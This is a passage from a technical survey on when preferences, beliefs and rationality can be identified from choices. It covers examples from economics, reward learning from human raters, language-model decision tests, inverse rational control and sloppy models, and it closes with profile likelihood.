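With s = 2, γ = 0.9 and R = 9, D is −0.81 and the manager replaces the engine 31% of the time. A less patient manager with γ = 0.8 and R = 7.53 behaves the same way. If every old engine costs the same extra amount to run, we cannot separate R from γ, however many buses we observe.

If savings differ between buses, the discount factor and R can be estimated separately, because a higher discount factor magnifies large savings more than small ones, while R is the same for every bus. But small differences in savings separate the two parameters only weakly. If s averages 2 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the parameters are scaled to have effects of equal size, the strong eigenvalue is still about 400 times the weak one. If an analyst assumes a value for the discount factor, the estimate of R will look precise even when the assumed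 value is wrong. Assuming 0.8 for the first manager would give an estimated replacement cost of 7.53 instead of 9, and the error would be hard to detect from records with little variation in savings.

### Motives towards other people

When someone gives money away, it could be because they want the other person to have it or because they dislike being ahead. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, point out that a common experiment cannot separate these motives. In a standard dictator game, one player divides a fixed sum T between themselves and a passive recipient. If the player keeps x, the recipient gets T − x, and the player is ahead by 2x − T. Suppose the player puts a weight of V on their own money and W on the recipient's, and loses G for each unit by which they are ahead. As long as they are ahead, utility changes with x at the rate

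$$V - W - 2G$$

so the observer can learn only this combination. Raising W by 2 and lowering G by 1 changes nothing. Other people predicting what the player will do in the next such game have the same problem.

Stanley and colleagues used a different game, in which the player chooses between two pairs of payoffs drawn at random from 1 to 5, so the total can vary independently of the gap. They fitted 526 candidate utility functions to the choices of 73 people and selected the best function for each number of parameters from one to nine. To test recovery, they simulated 73 players for each of these functions, with 60 games per player.

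| Parameters in the utility function | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average recovery correlation | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.44 |

Recovery generally falls as parameters are added, but the best function with seven parameters is recovered better than the one with six, because the form of the function matters as well as the number of parameters. These figures may overstate recovery for real people, because Stanley and colleagues drew the true parameters evenly from their whole allowed range. If real people resemble one another more closely, the correlations will be lower.

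The seven-parameter function fitted the real choices best after Stanley and colleagues adjusted for model complexity. It has weights for self-interest, altruism, envy (dislike of being behind) and guilt (dislike of being ahead), and three exponents that determine how quickly these motives grow with the amounts at stake.

| Parameter | Recovery correlation |
|---|---|
| Altruism | 0.86 |
| Self-interest | 0.83 |
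| Envy | 0.71 |
| Exponent for altruism | 0.67 |
| Guilt | 0.60 |
| Exponent for self-interest | 0.39 |
| Exponent for envy and guilt | 0.37 |

Exponents were generally the hardest to recover. With payoffs from 1 to 5, differences between payoffs never exceed 4, which makes it hard to tell a change in curvature from a change in weight. Multiplying all the weights by the same number also barely changed the fit, and the fitting algorithm often stopped early or drifted between scaled versions of the same weights. Stanley and colleagues therefore added a small penalty on large weights, which makes the algorithm converge on one answer, but the scale of the estimated weights then depends partly on the penalty.

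Group averages were more reliable than individual estimates. Stanley and colleagues simulated new choices from the 73 people's fitted parameters, then estimated the parameters again. They recovered the average exponent for altruism almost without bias, but their averages for the other two exponents were off by about a third of a standard deviation. A researcher could therefore say roughly how curved altruism is in this population but would know little about its curvature for any one person.

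### What more choices would cure

Among parameters that more choices can help recover, some need far more choices than others. If errors in the seven-parameter model behave like independent noise with variance inversely proportional to the number of games, raising the recovery of altruism from 0.86 to 0.90 would take about 90 games per player instead of 60. Raising the recovery of the self-interest exponent from 0.39 to 0.90 would take about 1,400. Over that many games, players might lose attention or their preferences might change.

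Observing more choices cannot separate altruism from guilt in dictator games with a fixed total, or the replacement cost from the discount factor when every engine offers the same saving. The observer would need games with different totals or engines with different savings. Even that variation would not separate the scale of the rewards from the choice sensitivity. If a Hessian fails to invert because the parameters are badly scaled, more accurate arithmetic can fix the problem without new data.

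A parameter that can be recovered in simulations may still be of little use for describing a person. Schaaf and colleagues had 47 people do the reversal task twice, five weeks apart. In the model with κ, the estimated learning rate for gains correlated between sessions at 0.62 to 0.74 for simulated people whose parameters stayed fixed, but at −0.09 to 0.12 for the real people. Task length cannot explain the gap, because the simulated people did the same number of trials. Either people's learning rates changed over the five weeks or the model misdescribes how they learn, and a longer session would not solve either problem.

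## When beliefs, rationality and attention are unknown too

Two train fares were enough to recover the commuter's weights on time and money because the observer knew everything else about how the commuter decides. In practice the observer may not know how sharply the commuter responds to differences in utility, how many minutes the commuter believes the train saves, or whether the commuter tends to take the train out of habit. Let m be the believed saving in minutes, c the extra price of the train, w_t and w_d the weights on a minute and a dollar, and η the strength of the habit. The log-odds of taking the train (the logarithm of its probability divided by the bus's) are then

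$$\eta + \beta\,(w_t\, m - w_d\, c) = (\eta + \beta\, w_t\, m) - \beta\, w_d\, c$$

This is a straight line when plotted against c. The choices determine only its height and slope, however many fares the observer sees, so every further unknown adds a null direction.

| Unknown to the observer | Unknowns | Recoverable combinations | What the observer can still conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both weights | 2 | 2 | A minute is worth 0.1 and a dollar 0.5 |
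| Also the choice sensitivity | 3 | 2 | A minute is worth 20 cents |
| Also the believed time saving | 4 | 2 | The whole time saving is worth 4 dollars |
| Also the habit | 5 | 2 | The commuter is indifferent when the train costs 4 dollars more |

Even in the last row, the observer can predict how the commuter will respond to any new fare, but cannot predict the response to a faster train or tell whether the commuter cares about time at all.

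### Attention and defaults in a single comparison

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, studies people who compare two options without examining them fully, such as the raters whose judgements companies use to train language models. Let Δ be the reward gap, meaning the difference in value that the person would see after taking in everything relevant. Xing models the log-odds of choosing the first option as

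$$\ell = \eta + \beta\Delta$$

where η is a default, such as a preference for whichever option comes first, and β measures attention and can differ from one comparison to the next. The form comes from the theory of rational inattention, in which people weigh the benefit of information against the cost of getting it, and β is 1 divided by that cost.

The information in one comparison follows in three steps.

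1. If the person chooses the first option with probability q, one choice carries Fisher information q(1 − q) about the log-odds ℓ.
2. Small changes in η, β and Δ change ℓ at rates of 1, Δ and β.
3. By the chain rule, the information about the three parameters is q(1 − q) times the product of this list of rates with itself:

$$I(\eta,\beta,\Delta) = q(1-q)\begin{pmatrix}1\\ \Delta\\ \beta\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & \Delta & \beta\end{pmatrix} = q(1-q)\begin{pmatrix}1 & \Delta & \beta\\ \Delta & \Delta^2 & \beta\Delta\\ \beta & \beta\Delta & \beta^2\end{pmatrix}$$

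Every row of the matrix is a multiple of (1, Δ, β), so the matrix has rank one and two independent null directions. The first is the familiar trade-off between sensitivity β and value Δ. In the second, Δ rises by a small amount and η falls by β times that amount. Asking more people to make the same comparison multiplies the matrix by a constant, so its rank stays at one.

An even split between two options may therefore mean that they are equally good, or that one is much better in a way that few people notice. Low attention makes Δ harder to estimate even when the observer knows both η and β, because the information about Δ is then β²q(1 − q), at most β²/4. Xing also derives a lower bound on the number of choices needed to tell which option is better. With no default, a gap of 1 in either direction and an error rate of at most 5%, the bound is 4 choices at β = 1 and more than 320 at β = 0.1.

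Adding new pairs of options does not solve the problem, since each new pair adds its own unknown attention and default. Xing proves that any rewards fit a set of comparisons if the defaults are free to vary. Without defaults, the comparisons still fit any rewards that rank each pair the way the majority did.

Analysts usually avoid this by assuming that attention is the same everywhere. With two options, this assumption gives the softmax rule, known in this setting as the Bradley–Terry model. The assumption can reverse a ranking. In Xing's example, three items A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0.

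| Comparison | True gap | Attention β | Share choosing the better item |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A with C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% |
| B with C | 1 | 2 | 88% |

The majority chooses the better option in every pair. But with equal numbers of each comparison, the Bradley–Terry model gives A a score of about 0.98, B about 1.11 and C 0, so it ranks B first. The large margin between B and C, which is due to attention, raises B's score.

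These data show that one scale of rewards cannot explain all three results. If it could, the log-odds for A over C would be 2.4, the sum of those for A over B and B over C, but they are 0.4. Xing looked for such inconsistencies in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. Among 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models, inconsistencies made up 4.2% of the variation in log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where a single scale was correct (p = 0.008). The misfit is small, and it may come from pooling different people and questions rather than from attention. Passing the test would not have shown that the model was right either, because a consistent default, such as a liking for familiar formats, also adds up along the scale and cannot be distinguished from reward.

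### What varying the conditions adds

An observer can separate β, Δ and η by changing the comparison in known ways. Suppose a shopper chooses plan A over plan B 67% of the time when A is listed first (a log-odds of 0.7). When the observer raises A's saving by 2 dollars, the share rises to 85% (a log-odds of 1.7). The gap between the plans has grown by 2 dollars, so β = (1.7 − 0.7)/2 = 0.5 per dollar. The observer then restores the original saving and lists A second, and the share falls to 57% (a log-odds of 0.3). If the default is purely an effect of order, reversing the order changes its sign, so η = (0.7 − 0.3)/2 = 0.2 and βΔ = 0.5. Plan A is therefore worth 1 dollar more to the shopper than plan B. The three conditions together give an information matrix of rank three.

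This works only if the interventions do not change the other parameters. Kristensen and Zhu (2026), in *Identification of Rational Inattention—Additive Random Utility Models*, derive the calculation for β, in which the cost of information equals the change in payoff divided by the change in log-odds. In their model, the change must be one that the agent can discover only by paying attention. If the shopper knows beforehand that plan A has become cheaper, the default also shifts towards A, and the calculation gives the wrong β. When the cost of information is high enough, the agent may pick the same option every time without looking, and we can then infer very little about payoffs or costs from the choices.

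Kristensen and Zhu also ask whether an observer can recover the beliefs that agents hold before they gather information. The observer can do so if the conditions vary enough and the observer can see everything that makes agents differ. If agents also differ in ways the observer can't see, the observer must assume that the agents' beliefs are close to the true frequencies.

Response times can also be informative, because they do not depend only on the product βΔ. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true gap in closeness was known, and sensitivity to it varied sixfold from person to person. The average response took 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest. Xing estimated that one response time gave 0.035 bits about the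 size of the gap, and one choice gave 0.0001. Both figures are small, and judging angles is much simpler than judging what one values.

### Beliefs and utilities

When the outcomes of choices are uncertain, different combinations of beliefs and utilities can lead to the same choice. Suppose a meal at a new restaurant may be bad, decent or excellent, with a utility of 0 for a bad meal and 1 for an excellent one. One diner gives a decent meal a probability of 0.4 and a utility of 0.5, and an excellent meal a probability of 0.3, so the meal's expected utility is 0.5. A more optimistic diner gives decent and excellent meals a probability of 0.4 each but values a decent one at only 0.25, which results in the same expected utility. If the diners choose by expected utility, only their choices about other restaurants could distinguish them.

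*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) tests how well an observer can separate these parameters in practice. In the model, an agent forms probabilities from the features of each option, calculates expected utilities and chooses by the softmax rule. Helzner fixes the utilities of the worst and best outcomes at 0 and 1, which removes the usual trade-off between the scale of utility and choice sensitivity. The 90% interval for sensitivity contained the true value in 45 of 50 simulated datasets. Estimates of beliefs and utilities remained very uncertain, with correlated errors, although each parameter passed a standard calibration check.

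Helzner acknowledges that sensitivity is recovered well partly because of the set-up. The choices determine only the products of sensitivity and differences in expected utility. The priors on beliefs and utilities limit how large those differences are likely to be, which helps determine the sensitivity.

One remedy is to add risky choices, in which the agent chooses between lotteries with stated probabilities, so its own beliefs don't affect the choice. Helzner proves that with enough sufficiently different lotteries, such choices determine both the utilities and the sensitivity. With three possible outcomes, at least three lotteries are necessary. But in 100 simulations, replacing 25 of 50 uncertain choices with risky ones narrowed the intervals for the utilities by only 0.8% and left the errors in the estimates about the same. It didn't detectably improve the estimates of sensitivity either,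 whereas doubling the number of uncertain choices from 25 to 50 cut their error by 27%.

The utilities in this experiment are structurally identifiable but not practically identifiable. Helzner did not choose the lotteries to be informative, so better ones might make the utilities practically identifiable. One suggestion is to offer a choice between the middle outcome for certain and an even chance of the best or the worst, which directly tests whether the middle outcome's utility is above 0.5.

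Helzner also applied the model to two language models from 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one task, each model chose which of several insurance claims to send for investigation. In another, it chose between gambles on urns whose contents were sometimes unclear. Each model made about 300 choices per task at each of five sampling temperatures, a setting that controls how random its output is. The table gives the estimated change in sensitivity per unit of temperature, with 90% intervals.

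| | Insurance claims | Urn gambles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −24.6 (−52.4 to −6.7) | −38.4 (−72.1 to −10.0) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −2.9 (−42.9 to 30.8) | −15.0 (−52.2 to 19.6) |

GPT-4o followed expected utility less closely at higher temperatures. The results for Claude are inconclusive. Helzner calculates that the experiment on the insurance task could reliably detect only a slope of about 36 or steeper, so it would probably have missed an effect as large as GPT-4o's.

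These estimates describe a three-step process as a whole. The language model wrote an assessment of each claim or gamble, an embedding model turned the text into 32 numbers, and the language model chose between the assessments. Temperature could have affected the writing, the choosing or both. The beliefs are also structurally unidentifiable in this application, because the belief part of the model has 64 or 96 free parameters, depending on the task, and 30 options provide at most 29 independent differences in expected utility. For the same reason, the urn experiment cannot test for ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown probabilities. Helzner notes that the model could represent it as pessimistic beliefs or as lower sensitivity. A higher sensitivity also does not mean that one language model is more rational than another in general.

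### Catching fireflies

Inverse rational control tries to recover an agent's rewards together with its beliefs about how the world works. It allows those beliefs to be false but assumes that the agent acts optimally given them. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Kwon, Schrater and colleagues, 2020) applies it to a virtual-reality task from neuroscience. A "firefly" appears briefly on a plain without landmarks, and the agent must steer to where it was and stop close enough to earn a reward. The agent can judge its position only from the apparent motion of the ground.

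An agent that keeps stopping short of a firefly might dislike the effort of travelling, or might believe that its controls move it further than they do. The two explanations predict different effects of distance. An agent that overestimates its speed should fall further short of more distant fireflies, while one that dislikes effort may ignore distant fireflies.

1. They train a neural network to act well for any combination of rewards and beliefs in a chosen range.
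2. The observer sees where the agent is and what it does, but not what it perceives, so they sample many sequences of perceptions that the agent might have had.
3. They calculate how probable the observed actions are under the current parameters, averaged over these sequences, and adjust the parameters to make them more probable.

Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow (2019), in an earlier paper with the same title, calculate error bars from the curvature of the likelihood. In almost every simulated case, the true value lay within the 95% interval. They give the size of the error bar for parameter i as

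$$2\,\big(I^{-1/2}\big)_{ii}$$

where I is the Fisher information matrix. The usual formula is 2√((I⁻¹)ᵢᵢ). The two agree when the estimates are uncorrelated, but otherwise the first is smaller. For the tenant's weights on floor area and rooms, it would imply a standard error of 0.25 instead of 0.32. It therefore understates uncertainty in the cases where beliefs and rewards are hardest to separate.

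In their reply to the reviewers of *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, Kwon and colleagues report that estimation errors fell roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of trajectories. They simulated 20 agents and used 10, 30 and 100 trajectories to estimate how strongly each agent believed its controls affected its forward and turning speeds. The errors were a few per cent or less. The main results used 500 trajectories, which is realistic for experiments in which subjects repeat the task hundreds of times.

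All of these tests used simulated agents that acted on beliefs and rewards of the assumed form. They show that the method works when its assumptions hold, but not that animals satisfy those assumptions. Daptardar and colleagues point out that a good fit to real data would not show this either. A partial check is possible with people, because experimenters can tell them which strategy to use or ask them afterwards which one they used, as *Inferring control objectives in a virtual balancing task in humans and monkeys* notes. With monkeys, experimenters have to rely on behaviour.

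### Values and irrationality

The methods so far all specify how the agent's choices depend on its values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can learn without that assumption. They split an agent into a reward function R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner represents all the agent's rationality, biases and mistakes. The observer knows the policy π completely and looks for pairs (p, R) with p(R) = π.

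Every reward function belongs to such a pair, because one possible planner returns π whatever the reward is. Observing the agent in more environments doesn't help, since a planner can be chosen to fit any behaviour there too. Someone who smokes every day but says they want to stop may enjoy smoking and be insincere, or may want to stop and lack self-control. Their statement doesn't settle which, because it is also behaviour to be explained.

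When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object.

1. Any pair that fits can generate the policy, by running the planner on the reward. The policy is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair.
2. Three degenerate pairs take only a few extra instructions to construct from the policy. One agent values nothing and follows π regardless. Another gets a reward of 1 for each action that π takes, and maximises its immediate reward. The third has the opposite rewards and minimises them. All three are therefore close to the minimum complexity.
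3. If (p, R) fits, so does the pair with both signs reversed, an agent that wants the opposite and is systematically bad at getting it. Reversing the signs takes very little code, so this pair is about as simple as the original.
4. A decomposition that people would accept as reasonable contains many details about which actions are mistakes and how serious they are. These details go beyond the policy, so the reasonable pair is more complex than the degenerate ones.

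They prove the second and third steps for any programming language that can express the operations briefly, but the fourth is a conjecture. They support it by noting that judgements of rationality vary between cultures, between people and even within one person, and that no one has found a simple rule for inferring values from behaviour. If the conjecture is right, a preference for simplicity favours the degenerate pairs. Even if it is wrong, the degenerate pairs may be about as simple as the reasonable one.

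The conjecture could fail if the shortest program for a person's policy simulated their brain and a short rule picked out their values inside that simulation. The reasonable pair would then be almost as simple as the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann's evidence suggests that people would disagree about the rule, but it does not show that no short rule exists.

"About as simple" also leaves room for differences that could matter. A common simplicity prior halves a theory's probability for each additional bit of program. If reversing the signs took 10 extra bits, the original pair would be about 1,000 times as probable as the reversed one. But program length depends on the programming language, and there is no agreed way to choose one, so an observer who relied on a 10-bit difference would be relying on the choice of language.

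Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding "normative assumptions" about what people value or what counts as a mistake. Observation alone cannot establish these assumptions. People often agree about when someone else is acting irrationally, which suggests that they already share some of them. For example, an observer might assume that people usually choose well in simple, familiar situations, and that sincere regret indicates a mistake.

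Knowing how the agent works inside can also help, because the theorem concerns only behaviour. Two chess programs might play identical moves, one by searching ahead for positions it scores highly and the other by looking up moves in a table. A programmer could read the scoring rule from the first program's code. This is harder to do with a brain, where the parts that represent values may not be separate from the parts that plan. Even with the chess program, someone has to decide that the scoring rule represents what the program values.

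In practice, researchers most often respond by considering only a restricted class of planners. The softmax rule with positive β is one such class, and requiring β to be positive is itself a normative assumption. A negative β with the sign of every reward reversed would give exactly the same choices, but would describe someone who tends to choose what they like least. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Owain Evans and colleagues that uses a somewhat larger class, with biases such as hyperbolic discounting, and infers the biases and preferences together. Restricting the class can make the rewards identifiable, but the inferred rewards are reliable only to the extent that the class describes how the person actually plans.

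### Precise estimates from a wrong model

A wrong model can give a precise answer and a perfect fit. Suppose the commuter mistakenly believes that the bus takes 30 minutes instead of 40, so that the train seems to save 10 minutes, not 20. With the true weights of 0.1 on a minute and 0.5 on a dollar, the commuter takes the train on 38% of mornings at the full fare and 68% at half fare. An observer who assumes that the commuter knows the timetable solves

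20 × (weight on a minute) − 3 × (weight on a dollar) = −0.5

20 × (weight on a minute) − 0.5 × (weight on a dollar) = 0.75

and gets 0.05 for a minute and 0.5 for a dollar. After 1,000 mornings at each fare, the Hessian gives the weight on a minute a standard error of 0.004. The true value is about 12 standard errors away. The model reproduces both frequencies exactly and would go on fitting at any other fare, so neither the curvature nor the fit gives any warning. The error would appear if the railway advertised a train that was 10 minutes faster. The commuter's log-odds would rise by 1, and the observer would have predicted 0.5.

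Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans describe several sources of such errors in their 2017 essay *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The observer may be wrong about what a person knows or can do, may leave out a bias, or may see only part of a long-term plan. For example, someone who watches a student for one evening may conclude that the student enjoys memorising vocabulary. Watching many students for one evening each would only make the observer more confident in that conclusion.

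Skalse and Abate's 2024 paper examines which mistaken assumptions are harmless. If the agent follows the softmax rule, a wrong value of β only rescales the estimated rewards, so the same policies remain optimal. A wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics may make the estimated rewards favour an action that the agent usually avoids, because potential shaping cancels only under the discount factor and dynamics used to construct it. This could happen for the hyperbolic discounter when a planner used a discount factor of 0.9.

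### Strategic settings

Inference becomes harder still when the agent is responding to other agents, who may also be trying to work out what it wants. Clifton, in *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* (2021), is concerned that AI systems could come into conflict by misjudging each other, and gives two reasons for this difficulty. There are more models to consider, since each agent may have beliefs about the others' beliefs, and so on. Agents may also deliberately conceal their preferences or build a reputation. A negotiator who wants to seem tough will walk away from some acceptable deals, and observing more of these negotiations may only reinforce the impression of toughness.

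Clifton illustrates the danger with the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a share s of a sum of money and a responder accepts it or leaves both with nothing. The responder regards shares below 0.4 as unfair. Accepting one costs the responder F in resentment, and rejecting it brings I in expected future gains from a reputation for toughness. The responder therefore accepts an unfair offer only if

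$$s > F + I$$

so the observed decisions depend only on the sum. A responder with F = 0.15 and I = 0.05 behaves exactly like one with F = 0.05 and I = 0.15, and both reject offers below 0.2.

Suppose that a new proposer, who has watched any number of these games, meets the responder in a game that both know will never be repeated. Reputation no longer matters, so the responder accepts anything above F. If F is 0.15, the best offer is slightly more than that. But a proposer who was 90% confident that F was 0.05 before watching the games will be just as confident afterwards. Offering just over 0.05 gives this proposer an expected payoff of about 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, compared with about 0.85 for offering just over 0.15, so the proposer makes the lower offer and the responder rejects it.

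Clifton chose the prior to produce this result. With these numbers, the proposer goes wrong only when more than about 89% confident in the wrong model. Watching anonymous games that the players knew were one-shot would have helped the proposer, because the responder's decisions in those games depend only on F.

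## Where the Hessian misleads and how to check it

The Hessian describes the curvature of the likelihood at one point, in one set of units. Its eigenvalues depend on those units, so they can make a well-determined parameter look poorly determined. They also don't show whether a distant set of parameters fits equally well.

### Units and coordinates

Suppose the tenant cares only about floor area and ceiling height. With heights in metres, the information per choice is 0.25 for the weight on area and 0.0001 for the weight on height, so height looks much weaker as a direction. If the letting agency switches to centimetres, the variance of the height differences rises from 0.0004 to 4 and the information about the weight on height rises to 1, which makes height the stronger direction even though the choices are the same. After 1,000 choices, the standard error is 3.2 per metre or 0.032 per centimetre,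 which is the same uncertainty in different units.

In general, suppose new parameters φ determine the old ones through θ = f(φ), and let J be the matrix of derivatives of θ with respect to φ. The Fisher information becomes

$$I_\varphi = J^\top I_\theta\, J$$

White, Tolman and colleagues (2016), in *The limitations of model-based experimental design and parameter estimation in sloppy systems*, point out that a suitable f can turn the eigenvalues into any positive numbers. But no smooth, invertible change of coordinates can create or remove a zero eigenvalue. If I_θ sends δ to zero, then I_φ sends J⁻¹δ to zero. For the commuter with one pair of fares, choices don't change when we add 3 to the weight on a minute and 20 to the weight on a dollar, which is the same as adding 180 to the weight on an hour and 0.2 to the weight on a cent.

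To rank the other directions, the observer needs a standard for comparing steps in different parameters. Chvykov and Hoel (2020), in *Causal Geometry*, get one from a second matrix, h, which measures how finely someone can set each parameter. The eigenvalues of h⁻¹g, where g is the Fisher information, do not depend on the coordinates. For an observer of choices, the prior's precision can serve as h. A prior standard deviation of 1 per metre is 0.01 per centimetre, so after 1,000 choices the information about ceiling height is 0.1 times the prior's precision in either unit.

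White and colleagues instead measure how far the predictions can move, relative to the noise in the data, as the parameters take all their possible values. A parameter that looks weak only because of its units will change the predictions if it is moved far enough. For example, a weight of 100 per metre would make 2 centimetres of ceiling height worth 2 units of utility, enough to clearly affect the tenant's choices. The weight on climate, however, can take any value without affecting choices within one city.

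### Curved ridges and separate maxima

Suppose an agent's log-odds of choosing one option over another are β × w, where neither the sensitivity β nor the reward difference w is known. The agent chooses the first option 73% of the time, so β × w = 1. At β = 1 and w = 1, the null direction of the Hessian raises β and lowers w by equal amounts. Changing each by 0.5 gives β = 1.5 and w = 0.5, where the Hessian's quadratic approximation predicts an equally good fit. But their product is 0.75, which implies that the agent would choose the first option 68% of the time. After 1,000 choices, that is more than three standard errors from the observed 73%. The values β = 4 and w = 0.25 fit perfectly but lie far from the straight line along the null direction.

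Taking logarithms solves this problem because log β + log w = 0 is a straight line. Other ridges have no obvious remedy. In *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates*, Browning and Simpson (2022) study a four-parameter model of tumour growth. The model has a single weak direction at the best fit, which corresponds to a curve through parameter space.

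The Hessian also gives no warning of separate maxima. Suppose a landowner can open a quarry for 4.4 now, earn 15 after a year and pay 10 to restore the land a year later. With these amounts in units of utility and a sensitivity of 1, the log-odds of accepting are

$$D(\gamma) = -4.4 + 15\gamma - 10\gamma^2$$

If the landowner accepts 73% of such offers, D = 1, and discount factors of 0.6 and 0.9 both fit exactly. Each is locally identifiable, and after 1,000 offers the Hessian at either gives a standard error of 0.024. An observer whose search stops at 0.6 would report a precise estimate and might never discover 0.9. Starting the search from many points would reveal both values.

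### Boundaries and singular points

A different problem arises when a landowner's discount factor is 0.75. D reaches its maximum of 1.225 there, so its slope is zero, which makes the Fisher information zero too. The implied standard error is infinite, but the choices still restrict the discount factor. Moving it by δ from 0.75 lowers D by 10δ². If the landowner accepts 77% of 1,000 offers, as the model predicts, values outside about 0.63 to 0.87 therefore fit noticeably worse. Halving the width of this range takes about 16 times as many offers, rather than the usual four.

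*Parameter Identifiability beyond the Fisher Information Approximation in Data-Driven Modeling* (Wang and Hao, 2026) proves a general version of this result for least-squares fitting. If the model fits the data exactly and the Fisher information is zero in some direction, second-order terms can still limit the error in that direction. In that case, a small error ε in the data moves the estimate by order √ε in that direction, compared with order ε in directions where the Fisher information is nonzero.

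When the fit is imperfect, the Hessian of the actual likelihood contains a term that the Fisher information omits. If the landowner accepts 80% of the offers, slightly more than the model predicts for any discount factor, the best estimate of the discount factor is 0.75. The Fisher information there is still zero, but the full Hessian gives a standard error of about 0.04. The two matrices agree for softmax choice with utilities that are linear in the parameters, but they can differ when utility depends on a parameter non-linearly. Wang and Hao show that, in a model of HIV infection, omitting the extra term can make the estimate of a parameter's uncertainty wrong by more than a factor of ten.

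At a boundary, the likelihood may have no maximum at which to compute a Hessian. If the commuter takes the train on ten mornings out of ten, the likelihood keeps rising as the utility difference grows. If a search stopped at a difference of 10, the curvature there would be almost zero and the standard error would be about 47. But a difference below about 1.5 would make ten trains in a row implausible, so the choices still give a useful lower limit. Helzner notes that a prior on the sensitivity gives a proper posterior in such cases, though its upper end then depends on the prior. At the opposite boundary, where the sensitivity is zero, the agent chooses at random, so the choices contain no information about beliefs or utilities.

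### The dispute over sloppiness

Even when the quadratic approximation is good, the observer must decide which eigenvalues count as large. *Experimental Collapse in Virophysics* (2026) notes that the number of large eigenvalues depends on the scaling, noise, sample size, model and experimental protocol, as well as on the chosen threshold. The observer's purpose also matters, because *Think before you fit* (2025) points out that an observer may be interested in only one combination of parameters. An agency that recommends ordinary flats may need only the tenant's combined weight on area and rooms. An architect who wants to estimate the weight on ceiling height with a standard error of 0.5 per metre would need about 40,000 choices.

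Researchers who study sloppy models often use the ratio of the smallest eigenvalue to the largest instead. In *Sloppy models can be identifiable*, Chis, Banga and Balsa-Canto (2014) argue that a small ratio does not show that parameters are unidentifiable. They examined six biological models, all sloppy by the usual standard, and found that every one was at least locally structurally identifiable. They also argue geometrically that an experiment that halves the uncertainty in every direction improves all the estimates but leaves the ratio unchanged. With 100 million choices, the tenant's weight on ceiling height would have a standard error of only 0.01 per metre, but the identifiable eigenvalues would still differ by a factor of about 5,000.

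In simulations of a six-gene network, Chis and colleagues selected experiments within a fixed budget by three criteria.

| Aim of the design | Smallest eigenvalue ÷ largest | Average confidence interval | Widest confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest determinant of the information matrix | 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 23.3% | 76.1% |
| Largest minimum eigenvalue | 8.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 16.9% | 57.8% |
| Narrowest spread of eigenvalues | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 22.8% | 80.5% |

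The design with the narrowest spread of eigenvalues gave worse estimates than the one that maximised the smallest eigenvalue. However, Chis and colleagues calculated the intervals, which are percentages of the parameter values, from the Fisher information, so the widest ones may be inaccurate. Gutenkunst (2007), in *Extracting falsifiable predictions from sloppy models*, warns that sloppiness makes such linear approximations dangerous, because the parameters can move a long way in a weak direction.

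Tönsing, Timmer and Kreutz (2014), in *Cause and Cure of Sloppiness in Ordinary Differential Equation Models*, trace wide spreads in the Hessian's eigenvalues largely to the data. Closely spaced measurements repeat much the same information, many measurements depend on only a few parameters, and parameters in different units have effects of very different sizes. For a gene network with 29 parameters, they selected 54 measurements from 53,040 possibilities and reduced the spread to 1.74 orders of magnitude. They used the true parameter values to choose the measurements and assumed that measurement errors could be adjusted freely, so this would be harder in a real experiment.

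Tönsing and colleagues add that the spread does not show which parameters a weak direction affects. One of the tenant's weak directions involves only ceiling height, and the other involves area and rooms.

The reply to these criticisms is that good predictions may need only the strong directions. Gutenkunst and colleagues had already made this point in *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology*, their survey of 17 models. White and colleagues agree that sloppiness and unidentifiability are distinct, since a model can have either without the other, but they also show that trying to identify every parameter can make predictions worse.

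Their example is the 48-parameter model of cell signalling that had predicted well despite its uncertain parameters. Other researchers had proposed five experiments that should determine every parameter to within 10%. White and colleagues simulated those experiments using a more detailed 70-parameter model in place of reality. Details that the smaller model omitted became important in the new experiments, so it fitted badly and lost much of its predictive power, even though its parameter estimates were precise. An observer who uses unusual choices to expose a weak direction takes a similar risk, because those choices may involve motives that the model omits.

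Chis and colleagues are right that a wide spread of eigenvalues does not establish unidentifiability. Identifiability depends on how large each eigenvalue is compared with the precision required. But many individual parameters in the survey stayed uncertain even with plentiful data, however one interprets the spread.

### Profile likelihood

Profile likelihood replaces the quadratic approximation with the likelihood itself. To find a 95% interval for one parameter, the observer takes four steps.

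1. Fix the parameter at some value.
2. Adjust all the other parameters to fit the choices as well as possible.
3. Record how far the log-likelihood falls below its value at the overall best fit.
4. Repeat across the parameter's whole range, and keep every value for which twice the fall is less than 3.84.

The threshold of 3.84 comes from the chi-squared distribution, which describes this quantity approximately in large samples. Wang and Hao call a parameter practically identifiable if the resulting interval is bounded in both directions.

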